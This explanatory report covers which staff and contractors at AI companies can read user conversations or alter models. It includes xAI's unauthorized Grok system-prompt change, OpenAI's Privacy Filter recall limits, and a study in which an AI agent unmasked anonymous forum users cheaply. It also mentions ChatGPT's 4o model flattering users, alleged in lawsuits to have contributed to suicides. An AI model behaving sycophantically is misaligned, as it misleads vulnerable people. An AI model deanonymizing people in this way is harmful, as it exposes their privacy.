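# Insider access to user conversations and model internals inside AI companies

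## What an AI company holds and who inside it can reach it

Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok), store what their users type. They also hold the models and the material used to make them. Some people who work for these companies can read users' conversations, some can open or change the models, and some can do both.

An insider is an employee, contractor or supplier's worker with authorised access to a company's systems or premises. A chat log is the stored record of a user's conversation with a model, including any attachments and account data. Human review means a person reading a user's conversation on the company's behalf, for any purpose. Most of what outsiders know about insiders' access comes from company statements, leaks, lawsuits and the press, so the source of each claim matters.

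### The path of one message

When someone uses a phone to ask a chatbot about a rash, the app encrypts the message before sending it, so the operators of the café's wifi and the phone network see only scrambled data. OpenAI states that it encrypts consumers' content in transit "between you and OpenAI". This protects a message from everybody between the two ends of the connection, but the company is one of those ends. In a messaging app with end-to-end encryption, the far end is a friend's phone, and the app's operator only passes along text it can't read. With a chatbot, the far end is a program on the company's servers, which have to decrypt the message because the program uses the words to work out its reply.

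Companies also encrypt what they store. OpenAI says it encrypts business customers' data with AES-256 at rest and TLS 1.2 or later in transit. Encryption at rest prevents someone who steals a disk from reading the data. But the company's own software has to decrypt the data whenever a user opens an old chat, and the same software can decrypt it for an employee.

After the message arrives, there are five points at which a person could read it.

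1. While the model is answering, the text sits unscrambled in the server's memory. An engineer tracing a fault on that machine could see it, unless the company uses special hardware that shuts its operators out.
2. The server then saves the exchange as a chat log, which support staff, lawyers or anyone else with the right permission can open. On its help page about consumer data, OpenAI says it deletes cleared chats within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal reasons. It may keep a copy of even a "temporary" chat for up to 30 days, and some content sits on suppliers' systems.
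3. Automatic classifiers, which are programs that score text for signs of violence, fraud and the like, scan the conversation. Nobody reads anything at this step, but a flag can send the chat to a safety reviewer.
4. The company may pick the chat as part of a sample for people to rate. According to leaked internal documents that Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes, OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to do this, and what they read can include whole conversations.
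5. The company may copy the chat into training data, where researchers who prepare or inspect that data can read it. OpenAI says that it may use consumers' prompts, images and files this way, depending on their settings, and that by default it leaves out business accounts.

OpenAI's promise to delete cleared chats within 30 days has another exception, for chats that the company has already de-identified (stripped of details that show who they are about) and separated from the user's account. A user who clears a chat may therefore delete only the copy that still identifies them.

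### What else the company holds

A model's internals are its weights, its training data, the code that runs the training, and its system prompt. The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions the company gives the model before the user's first message.

An AI company also holds very large amounts of ordinary business data. Three OpenAI engineers report in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) that the company's internal data platform holds more than 600 petabytes across 70,000 datasets and has over 3,500 internal users. Their examples concern user counts and product metrics, and they don't say how much conversation text, if any, the platform holds.

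Reading, copying and altering do different damage, and which one matters most depends on the material:

| Material | If an insider reads it | If an insider copies it | If an insider alters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | A stranger learns of a user's illness, affair or business plan | The secret leaves the company's control and can serve for blackmail | Nobody can trust the record of what the user or the model wrote |
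| Training data | Personal details come out, and the reader learns what the model learned from | A rival saves the cost of collecting it | The next model may pick up a planted habit or blind spot |
| Code | The reader learns the company's methods and may spot security holes | A rival can reuse the methods | A hidden flaw can open a way into other systems |
| System prompt | Usually little | Usually little | Every user's answers can change at once |
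| Weights | Almost nothing, since the numbers mean little to the eye | The copier can run the model without the company's safeguards | The model misbehaves, perhaps only in rare situations |

The harm from exposed chat logs is done once the wrong person reads them on a screen, so blocking downloads does not prevent it. For model weights, nearly all the danger comes from copying. Insiders can also copy files without downloading them. Prosecutors say that an OpenAI engineer charged with planting a recording device also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*.

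The best-known case of altering involved a system prompt. In May 2025 Grok began giving users answers about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and admitted that someone had got around its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It had given a similar explanation for an incident that February, attributing the change to a former OpenAI employee, according to The Decoder. Both explanations are xAI's own accounts of its failures. After the May incident, xAI promised extra checks and a round-the-clock monitoring team. It also began publishing its system prompts, according to a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, so it apparently saw little harm in people reading them.

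### The kinds of insider

Support staff open a chat log when a user asks for help. Safety reviewers can open one after a classifier or complaint flags it, and the user probably doesn't know. Anthropic says that only designated members of its Trust & Safety team may review flagged conversations, and only when their evaluation requires it.

Engineers keep the servers and databases running. They seldom have a reason to read any particular conversation, but because they build and repair the access controls, they tend to have the widest technical reach of anyone. Researchers handle training data in bulk and work with the weights. Anthropic says on its help page *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* that it separates chats from the user's ID before any review for model improvement, and that a small number of people involved in training can see them. If a user has switched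 model improvement off but a classifier flags their chat, Anthropic may still use it to improve its internal safety models or for safety research.

Unlike engineers, raters who work for suppliers read conversations as their job and need access to little else. They see no usernames, but above the prompt they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes hints at where they live, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*.

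Executives rarely need their own tool for reading chats, since they can ask someone who has one. But they may have access to more business data than their job titles suggest. Emma Tang, who helped build OpenAI's data agent, told VentureBeat that "at some point it's all in the same database", and a senior leader can combine sales data, engineering metrics and product analytics in a single query.

### Who may look, who could, and who has

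Public arguments about access often run together what the rules permit, what the systems make possible and what people have actually done.

Company policies mostly describe when staff are permitted to open user content. OpenAI lists four reasons authorised staff and suppliers may do so: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support or fixing faults, handling legal matters, and improving models unless the user has opted out. Anthropic's wording sounds stronger. By default, its employees "cannot access your conversations" unless the user consents while giving feedback or the company needs a review to enforce its usage policy. But if the Trust & Safety team can open conversations, access is technically possible, and how many other people could get it depends on the quality of Anthropic's controls, which a reader can't judge from the policy's wording.

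Employees may be able to reach much more than they are permitted to. In written testimony for a US Senate hearing, Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, described long periods when security holes would have let "hundreds of other engineers" bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. His account is first-hand, but it concerns models rather than chat logs and describes OpenAI as it was some years ago.

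A well-built system lets people access only what they have permission to access. Xu and colleagues say that OpenAI's data agent answers an employee's questions using only tables that the employee already has permission to query. This guards against employees using the agent to bypass their permissions, but it does not narrow the permissions they already have.

The scarcest evidence is of employees actually looking at what they can reach. In June 2025 OpenAI's detection systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia, as the company confirmed in a statement quoted by The Standard. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police, and management decided against it, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Eight months later, according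 to the authorities, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in a mass shooting, which is how the public came to learn that anyone at OpenAI had considered the chats.

### Four terms for controlling access

Least privilege is the rule that each person gets only the access their task requires. For example, a hotel cleaner's key card opens the rooms on one floor but not the safe in the manager's office.

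Standing access is permission that stays active even when there is no current reason to use it. A neighbour who keeps your spare key for emergencies has standing access to your house, because the key also works when there is no emergency.

Just-in-time access is permission granted for one stated task and withdrawn after a set time, like a plumber's door code that works only on Tuesday from nine to twelve. If the plumber is dishonest or loses the code, it can be misused only during those three hours.

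An audit log records who opened what and when, and the people it records cannot alter it. The log does not by itself stop anyone from opening anything, and it deters people only if they expect somebody to read it.

Anthropic says it bases employees' access to systems on least privilege. OpenAI says it monitors and logs all access to user content and limits it to people with a "need to know". That phrase explains why someone may look at the content, but not whether their permission ends when the need does.

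### How outsiders find out

Policies and help pages are the easiest evidence to get. Users can learn from them what the company has committed to, in wording its lawyers have presumably reviewed, but almost nothing about how often anyone looks at users' conversations. Users can also miss these pages entirely. Constantin recounts that when Cox's outlet, 404 Media, asked OpenAI where it tells users that humans may read their chats, the company did not answer, and it pointed to a help page only after the article had appeared.

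Leaks supply details that policies leave out. OpenAI's help page says "trusted service providers" may improve model performance, and Cox's documents showed that this involves hundreds of contractors and a project with a codename. A leak can't establish how typical the leaked material is, because the leaker either chose it or had nothing else.

Court filings can be more specific still, but a complaint is one side's account. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), prosecutors' complaint against the OpenAI engineer includes dates, camera footage and a statement that the engineer had no authority to enter the room in question. The public record doesn't show that any court has tested these claims yet. Allegations in civil suits can be less reliable. In September 2026 people who were present at the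 British Columbia shooting sued OpenAI, and one of them alleged "on information and belief" that the company's head of global affairs, or someone in that chain of command, had overruled the safety team. Lawyers use that phrase for things the plaintiff believes but doesn't know first-hand. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer called the claim about the global affairs chief "absolutely false". If the case goes on, the two sides may have to produce internal documents, which would be better evidence than either statement.

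Press reports often rely on anonymous sources. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, cites five people familiar with the matter, who said that staff had raised concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026) summarizes those concerns as covering access to code, research documents and internal tools, and reports OpenAI's reply that it keeps sensitive systems protected. Agreement among five sources makes the account more credible, but a reader can't tell which teams they worked on or whether the company has since fixed what they saw.

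Company security reports come closest to an outside check. OpenAI says on its page for business customers that it has completed a SOC 2 audit, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls against a standard set of criteria. A customer can learn from such a report that the company restricts access to stored data, and perhaps that the restriction worked when the auditor tested it, but not whose chats employees opened.

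## When employees read user conversations

AI companies give five main reasons for letting staff read user conversations: investigating suspected abuse, investigating security incidents, responding to courts, improving models, and helping users who have asked for support. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies of five chatbots and concluded that users typically can't find out whether the company has selected a particular conversation for review.

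### What the policies permit

According to its help page as of December 2, 2026, OpenAI gives "a limited number of authorized OpenAI personnel" and service providers access to conversations from consumer accounts (individuals' free and paid plans). The same page asks users not to enter "sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used". In its *US privacy policy* (2026), updated September 10, OpenAI also reserves the right to prevent misuse by "monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms". Software presumably does most of that monitoring, since no workforce could read all the content.

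Anthropic's two undated help pages on employee access to user conversations don't quite match. One says employees cannot access conversations by default, with two exceptions. The other mentions people in model training, whom the first page leaves out.

In its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), last updated in October, Google asks users, "Please don't enter confidential information that you wouldn't want a reviewer to see." Its reviewers, some of whom work for service providers, read a subset of chats, judge whether Gemini's answers were poor or harmful, and suggest better ones. They also read chats to deal with violations of Google's terms. Google says it disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to service providers.

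When Christakis read xAI's policies in February 2026, they allowed "authorized personnel" to review Grok chats for "specific business purposes". *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes only Google and OpenAI, of the six developers it studied, as discussing human review for model training. It covers Microsoft's and Meta's policies as they stood in May 2025.

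| Company and date of wording | Who may read | Stated purposes | What the user can switch off | How long the company keeps reviewed chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September and December 2026 | Authorised staff and service providers | Abuse and security incidents, support and faults, legal matters, model improvement | Model improvement | No separate period; may keep content from banned accounts longer, with no stated limit |
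| Anthropic, undated | Designated Trust & Safety staff; a small number of people in model training | Enforcing the usage policy, feedback, model improvement | Model improvement | Flagged chats up to 2 years; their safety scores up to 7 |
| Google, October 2026 | Trained reviewers, including service providers' staff | Model improvement, safety, violations of terms, feedback | Review for improvement, but not for safety | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes the chat |
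| xAI, February 2026, according to Christakis | "Authorized personnel" | Model improvement, security incidents and misuse, legal obligations | Model training | No separate period |
| Microsoft, May 2025, according to King and colleagues | No mention of human review for training | Trains on chats; purposes of any human review not given | Model training | No separate period given |
| Meta, May 2025, according to King and colleagues | No mention of human review for training | Trains on chats; purposes of any human review not given | No clear opt-out | No separate period; keeps information "as long as we need it" |

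### What stays on after a user opts out

The switches in the table mostly control whether chats are used to improve models, and none of them stops a safety review. Google publishes more detail about this than other companies do. When a Gemini user turns off the Keep activity setting, Google stops using new chats to improve its models and stores them for 72 hours. During that time it still uses them to protect itself, its users and the public, "including with help from human reviewers".

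Sending feedback can also override a user's privacy settings. If a Gemini user with Keep activity off sends feedback about an answer, Google also collects up to 24 hours of their earlier chats. Trained teams review the material, and Google may keep it for three years. Christakis found that at OpenAI and xAI, one click on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button lets the company train on the entire conversation, including any health details in it, even if the user has opted out of training.

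At Anthropic, the training choice also affects how long the company keeps data. Anthropic announced in *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) that it would keep data for five years if the user allows training. King and colleagues report that the period is otherwise 30 days. Christakis notes that users who allow training can still remove a chat sooner by deleting it.

Chats flagged by a safety classifier can remain on a company's servers after the user deletes them. If Anthropic's systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Google also keeps reviewed chats after deletion. Its users can clear their activity and believe the chats are gone while the company keeps a copy, disconnected from their account, for up to three years. The chats kept longest are often those a classifier flagged, which are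 also among the ones a user would most want deleted.

### Business accounts and programming access

Companies that pay for AI usually get better terms than individuals. King and colleagues found that developers typically leave enterprise customers' data out of training unless the customer opts in, which they call a "two-tiered system". But OpenAI says the administrators of a ChatGPT business account may be able to open its users' content, so the person most likely to read an employee's chats may be a coworker.

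When a business customer deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days. Flagged chats are an exception, and Anthropic applies the same two-year and seven-year limits to them as it does for consumers.

Software developers can send text to a model without the chat app by using an API, a connection that lets one program use another. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of this traffic, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days so that it can look for abuse. Customers whom OpenAI approves can instead have zero data retention, which means the company leaves their content out of the logs. This is a much stronger protection than a rule about who may read the logs, because there is no logged content for employees to read.

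Even so, OpenAI reserves some exceptions to zero data retention. Its software scans images and files for child sexual abuse material, and the company keeps any suspect image for a person to check. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* explains that the company is legally required to report such material. For certain models, OpenAI may also withdraw zero retention from a customer, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Staff may then read whatever the classifiers flag.

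Anthropic went further and withdrew the option for all its strongest models. Since June 9, 2026, businesses that use Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 or their successors have had to let the company keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic argues in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For instance, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one gets through, and a system that deletes each request after answering it can't detect the pattern.

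By default, no Anthropic staff can read these retained conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled route, for example after a classifier flags something, and a log they can't alter records every access. Anthropic makes this commitment about the log to the organisations that had to give up zero retention, but on its page for consumers it promises only "strict access controls" and a need-to-know rule. OpenAI says it logs all access to consumers' content, but doesn't say there whether the people whose access is logged could change the log.

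Competition has since softened Anthropic's position. On August 19, OpenAI announced that it was testing a way to look for misuse across related requests without keeping customers' data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Automated systems send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI also offers a version in which it stores the content in encrypted form and keeps it from human reviewers unless the law requires otherwise. Anthropic is now introducing its own automated monitoring system that lets customers hold the retained data themselves if they choose. Until that is ready, Anthropic is letting eligible customers use its Fable models with zero retention for internal applications, according to its *Covered Models*.

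Consumers have fewer such options. Meta has begun to roll out an Incognito Chat mode in which its servers store nothing and process a question only to answer it, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*. Christakis proposes that every provider offer a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health. Providers would not sample these chats for quality checks and would send them to a human reviewer only in exceptional cases that an outsider could later audit.

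### What two studies of the policies found

King and colleagues at Stanford University studied how Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI use their customers' chats. They gathered 28 documents by following links from each company's main privacy policy and chat interface. Team members sorted passages from these documents by hand into categories based mostly on California's consumer privacy law, and a colleague checked each person's work.

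The researchers' main finding is that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies didn't mention AI training. The researchers relied on one notice in its chatbot's interface, and their comparison table lists Amazon's practice as "Not Specified". The paper is also inconsistent about storage. In the text, every developer appears to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks, but in the table only Amazon, Meta and OpenAI do. The table may cover only ordinary chats and leave out these exceptions.

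The finding that seems strongest to an outsider is that, in nearly every case, the researchers found practices in help pages and supplementary notices that the company's main privacy policy didn't mention. For OpenAI alone, they had to read six documents. If trained researchers found this hard, few people with a medical question will manage it.

Christakis, a law professor at Université Grenoble Alpes, covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. He collected policies, help pages and screenshots between February 1 and 23, 2026, and when the documents were ambiguous, he said so instead of guessing. He found that all five companies reserve the right to have people read chats but rarely explain how chats are selected for review. He praises Google as the only provider that warns users in the interface. This seems to overstate the difference between Google and the others,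 because the warning he cites is on Google's privacy page for Gemini, and King and colleagues had already found a similar request from OpenAI in 2025.

Neither study can establish what employees do, and Christakis says he didn't audit any company's systems. A company may rarely use a right it reserves, since lawyers tend to write policies broadly. Or people may be reading much more than a customer would guess from the policy. King and colleagues cite a *Business Insider* investigation in which contract workers training Meta's AI said they routinely saw information identifying the users whose chats they read.

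### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The most detailed public report on a safety review at an AI company concerns Jesse Van Rootselaar, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia whose account OpenAI's systems flagged in June 2025. Over several days, Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence to the chatbot. According to *Wall Street Journal* reporting relayed by The Decoder, about a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some of them thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police.

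OpenAI suspended the account but made no report. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the activity hadn't met the company's bar of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The shooting, at a school in Tumbler Ridge on February 10, 2026, killed eight people and wounded at least 25 others. Police identified Van Rootselaar, whom they found dead at the scene, as the suspect. OpenAI contacted police once it learned of the attack.

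Later that month OpenAI wrote to Canada's AI minister that it had made its criteria for reporting users more flexible, and that it would have reported this account under the new ones. OpenAI had set the earlier criteria itself. Its current US privacy policy allows it to share a user's data with the authorities if it decides "in our sole discretion" that the user has broken its terms, or to protect public safety.

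People who think AI companies read too much of what users write can cite this case. Employees of a private company discussed what one person had typed into what feels like a private conversation. Most people who write about shootings are novelists, gamers or people having a bad night, and safety reviewers will inevitably read some of their chats too. In November 2025 OpenAI said 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 of them (an invented rate, for illustration), reviewers would open the chats of 8,000 harmless people a week.

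Others complain that OpenAI did too little with what it had read. Its staff were alarmed by what they saw, and some wanted to call the police. A company that justifies reading people's chats on grounds of safety is in an awkward position when it finds a worrying one and doesn't report it. The people suing OpenAI over the shooting make a similar complaint.

If OpenAI had forbidden its staff to read any conversations, the classifier would still have flagged Van Rootselaar's account, and software could have suspended it. Everything OpenAI did to Van Rootselaar in June 2025 could therefore have happened without a human reader, and events would have gone much as they did. But employees would not have argued about calling the police. That argument did not lead to a call under the old criteria, but it was the point at which the company could have decided differently.

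OpenAI could in theory let software report users to the police automatically. At the hypothetical error rate above, police would receive 8,000 mistaken reports a week, and officers would have to read the chats to sort them out. Many users would like that even less than having company employees read them. No one knows whether a report in June would have prevented the attack the following February. Van Rootselaar had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox, so ChatGPT wasn't the only place with warning signs.

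OpenAI plans to keep using human reviewers. In OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the company was developing encryption that would make chats "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI". In the same paragraph, Stuckey made an exception for threats to life and other serious misuse, which automated systems might pass to "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers". The post doesn't explain how those reviewers would read chats that OpenAI can't access.

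### The *New York Times* demand for 20 million chats

Stuckey was writing about access by the *New York Times*, which is suing OpenAI over its use of the newspaper's articles and wanted users' conversations as evidence. According to OpenAI, the newspaper first asked for 1.4 billion conversations, hoping to find people using ChatGPT to get around its paywall. The court ruled on a demand for 20 million consumer chats, which OpenAI had picked at random from December 2022 to November 2024. Business and API customers were not affected.

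In a lawsuit like this one, each side can make the other produce relevant documents, and a company's internal rules about who may read them don't override a court order. According to Stuckey's post, a "small, audited" legal and security team at OpenAI could open the stored chats, but only to meet legal obligations, and the newspaper's lawyers and the technical consultants they hired could read them under a duty not to make them public. OpenAI said it was removing names, passwords and other identifying details first, and that it would press for the lawyers to work in a secure environment.

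OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that seemed to contain text from the newspaper. It says the *Times* refused. A plaintiff might understandably not want the defendant to choose the evidence, but the offer would have kept nearly all the sampled users' chats from being handed over. OpenAI also complained that the newspaper's lawyers had cited another AI company's agreement to hand over 5 million private chats in an unrelated case.

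Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole de-identified sample. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order on January 5, 2026, rejecting the argument that the court should have chosen the less intrusive search.

It is hard to say how much reading follows from such an order. Reading 20 million chats at one minute each would take one person more than 160 working years, so the lawyers will surely rely on software and read what it finds. The chance that a stranger reads any particular user's conversation is therefore small. But the people in the sample are not parties to the lawsuit, and they could not have refused through any of the settings described above.

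## Contractors who rate chats, and how personal details are removed

AI companies pay people to read samples of real conversations and judge the chatbot's answers. Many of these raters work for outside suppliers. They see ordinary chats as well as alarming ones, because a chat can be selected even if nothing went wrong in it. Companies first try to remove personal details with software, but it makes mistakes and leaves in many facts that could identify someone.

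### How the work runs

A company can count how often its chatbot crashes without reading anyone's messages, but that count doesn't show whether the chatbot's advice was good. It can also pay people to judge answers to invented questions, but these tend to be tidier than real conversations, in which users make typos, change the subject and keep returning to the same worry.

Some faults are easier to see in real conversations. According to the leaked OpenAI documents that Cox obtained, raters help train ChatGPT not to present itself as a person and to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter users and agree with them. The thumbs-up button is a poor tool for reducing sycophancy, since a user who enjoys flattery may well press it. Several lawsuits allege that OpenAI's over-flattering 4o model contributed to users' suicides.

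The work usually goes through five steps:

1. Software picks a sample from the chats that the company's rules allow it to use.
2. More software detaches the account name and tries to mask personal details in the text.
3. A rater opens the task and sees the user's prompt, sometimes the whole conversation, and one or more answers.
4. The rater scores each answer, picks the better of two, or writes a critique.
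5. The company trains on the results. A common method is to train a second model to predict which answers raters prefer. That model can then score millions of answers that nobody reads, and the company adjusts the chatbot towards the kind that score well.

The fullest public description of a rating task concerns Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026) uses another set of leaked documents to describe how contractors rate its picture editing. A contractor sees the user's request, the original picture and two edited versions, according to TechSpot's *Report finds that Microsoft Copilot's human reviewers can see users' uploaded photos*. The contractor checks whether Copilot made the requested change, left the rest of the picture alone, avoided visible defects and produced a good picture overall. If the user asked for a cup on the table, the cup should be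 the only difference. The instructions tell contractors to trust their gut reaction and, when in doubt, go with their first impression.

### Project Lily

OpenAI's codename for its rating work is Project Lily. Cox revealed the project on September 14, 2026, using leaked internal documents and real prompts. OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read what Cox calls "a massive stream" of users' prompts. Two weeks later, Cox wrote that OpenAI has thousands of contractors, but only some review real prompts.

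Constantin reports that raters see no username, but that the summary of ChatGPT's memories above the prompt sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for before. The summary presumably helps raters judge whether an answer suits the user, but it also shows them details from other conversations. A rater could therefore see both a person's medical question and their job search, even if the person used separate chats to keep them apart.

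OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information before prompts reach the raters, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through, so the central claim doesn't rest on the leak alone. One person who works with the prompts said they didn't think users imagined "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations. This is one worker's guess, though a plausible one.

Neither the reports nor OpenAI's reply gives the number of chats that raters read. As an invented example, 500 raters who each read 100 chats a day, 250 days a year, would read 12.5 million chats a year. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in early 2026, so even if every chat came from a different person, raters would read chats from only about one user in 70, though that is still millions of people.

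### Raters at Microsoft, Meta and elsewhere

The Copilot raters see pictures as well as words. Cox reports that at least hundreds of people do this work. One said that faces are "always uncensored" and that many requests are sexual and "dubiously consensual". On an internal message board, contractors described requests to shorten a woman's skirt or enlarge her breasts. One opened a task containing eight upskirt photos, and another reported a prompt that seemed designed to produce a suggestive picture of a group of young girls.

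Microsoft pays these contractors to decide which edit came out better, not to flag such material. One complained of having to judge "what model generated the appropriate bust size". The women in the photos may never have used Copilot, so they may have had no chance to change its settings or accept its terms.

Microsoft responded that it uses customer data "as described in our terms of use", including to improve its products and enforce its code of conduct, according to Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026). This response doesn't dispute the contractors' accounts or explain why faces stay visible. King and colleagues found no mention of human review for training in Microsoft's policies as of May 2025. At least one company, Prolific, hires the contractors. It did not reply to Cox, but its guidelines warn that researchers can't fully control what a generative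 AI will show participants.

Meta's raters made a similar complaint about text in 2025. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) summarises *Business Insider*'s interviews with four contract workers, whom Meta had hired through Alignerr and Outlier, two platforms that recruit people to train AI. The workers said they had seen real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and that some users had sent selfies and explicit photos to a chatbot they treated as a friend or romantic partner.

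The workers also said that unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other Silicon Valley clients. This is an estimate from memory by four people who each saw only their own tasks, though they had worked for several clients and could compare them.

Meta replied that it has strict policies on access to personal data, limits what contractors see, and tells them how to handle any personal information they come across. It added that on projects to personalise its AI, contractors may see "certain personal information" as part of the work. Some of what the workers described on those projects may therefore have been included deliberately.

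Anthropic and Google have had no comparable leak. Both confirm that people review some chats, as Constantin notes, but outsiders can't tell from either company's statements what a rater sees on screen.

The practice is older than chatbots like these. In 2019 the *Guardian* reported that Apple's contractors regularly heard extremely sensitive Siri recordings, and Bloomberg reported that thousands of people were reviewing and transcribing Alexa recordings for Amazon. A typed conversation can contain much more than a voice command, because people use chatbots to think through problems they wouldn't bring to a voice assistant.

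### How a filter masks personal details

OpenAI says it uses a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information from chats before raters see them. In April 2026 it released a version of the model that anyone can download, so outsiders can see how it works. OpenAI itself uses a version with extra training.

The filter divides a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates how likely each token is to be harmless or to belong to one of eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web links, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It also estimates whether the token begins, continues or ends a personal detail, or is a complete one. A second step then chooses the most likely sequence of labels for the whole text, which makes the filter less likely to mask only half of a phone number. Other software can then replace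 each marked passage with a placeholder.

In OpenAI's example, an employee named Maya Chen writes to Jordan about a product launch. The filter masks both names, the launch date, a file number, Chen's email address and her phone number. The remaining text still shows that the email is about the timeline for a launch planned for the second quarter, so a colleague could probably guess who sent it.

In the filter's model card, a technical document about the model, OpenAI (2026) reports two kinds of accuracy. Recall is the share of personal details that the filter catches. Precision is the share of what it marks that really is personal. For privacy, recall matters more, since low precision mainly spoils the text by masking harmless words. Recall varies widely between tests:

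| What OpenAI tested | Recall |
|---|---|
| Invented texts in six European languages | 98.0% |
| Invented medical and legal questions | 79.5% |
| The same kind of questions, after extra training on a tenth of the training examples | 96.0% |
| Phone numbers, with words just before them that explain what they are | 91.9% |
| Phone numbers with no explanation | 31.8% |
| Addresses, with words just before them that explain what they are | 41.4% |
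| Personal details with digits spelled out as words | 67.4% |

The downloadable filter missed about a fifth of the personal details in the medical and legal questions, which are probably closest to what worries people about raters. OpenAI attributes this partly to unusual account numbers in that dataset. A little extra training raised recall to 96%, so OpenAI's internal version may well do better than the public one. But the model card gives no figures for real ChatGPT conversations, which would matter most to users.

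The filter also protects some people better than others. When an explanation came just before the personal detail, recall was 95.6% in English, 74.1% in Bengali and 71.5% in Turkish. Elsewhere, the model card lists 86.3% for what appears to be the same English test, with no explanation for the difference. OpenAI warns that the filter may miss names that are uncommon or that follow conventions underrepresented in its training data.

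People can also defeat the filter without trying to. In one test, a user announces that "marigold" will stand for their electricity account number, chats about other things for a while, and then gives the number for "marigold". The longer the gap, the more often the filter misses the number. OpenAI suspects the training data contained too few examples of this kind.

OpenAI acknowledges these limits, writing that the filter is not "an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee" and should be one of several layers of protection. For medical, legal and other sensitive text, it recommends keeping a way for people to review the results. That is sensible advice for a hospital whose own staff can check its records, but it is less useful for rated chats, because the filter is supposed to make those chats safe for people to read.

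Even a filter with high recall can leave many chats exposed, because one chat may contain many identifying details. Suppose a filter catches each detail with 97% probability, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all ten details in a chat is 0.97^10, or about 74%, so about 26% of such chats would still leak at least one. With 98% recall, close to the filter's best result, about 18% would leak at least one detail, and with 79.5% recall, about 90% would.

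These figures are rough because OpenAI's main recall scores count tokens, so a "miss" can be half of a surname, and because real mistakes aren't independent. If a filter misses an unusual name once, it will probably miss it every time it appears. Because mistakes cluster this way, fewer chats leak than calculated, but each of those chats tends to leak more, and people with unusual names are most exposed.

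### Identifying someone without a name

Even a perfect filter of this type would not make a chat anonymous. A user asking for advice about going back to work might mention that she is a midwife, has twins and grew up in Portugal. The filter has no category for jobs, children or where someone grew up. It would probably mask the name of her city, but she could still reveal it by complaining about a local tram strike.

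If the city has 500,000 people and one in 2,000 is a midwife, it has 250 midwives. If one in 50 of them has twins, that leaves five. If one person in 100 grew up in Portugal, the expected number of matches is 0.05, so anyone else is very unlikely to fit. I invented the shares and assumed the three facts are unrelated, but real chats often contain far more facts than this.

Researchers have known for decades that a few facts can identify a person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known finding that the combination of postcode, birth date and gender is unique for 87% of Americans. The labour of searching used to protect people, but AI can now do that work for little money. The researchers took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn profiles. They turned each person's comments into a short profile,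 removed names, account handles and links, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of the users (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers note that the rate would be lower for users who try to stay anonymous, because people who link to their LinkedIn profile are easier to find than most.

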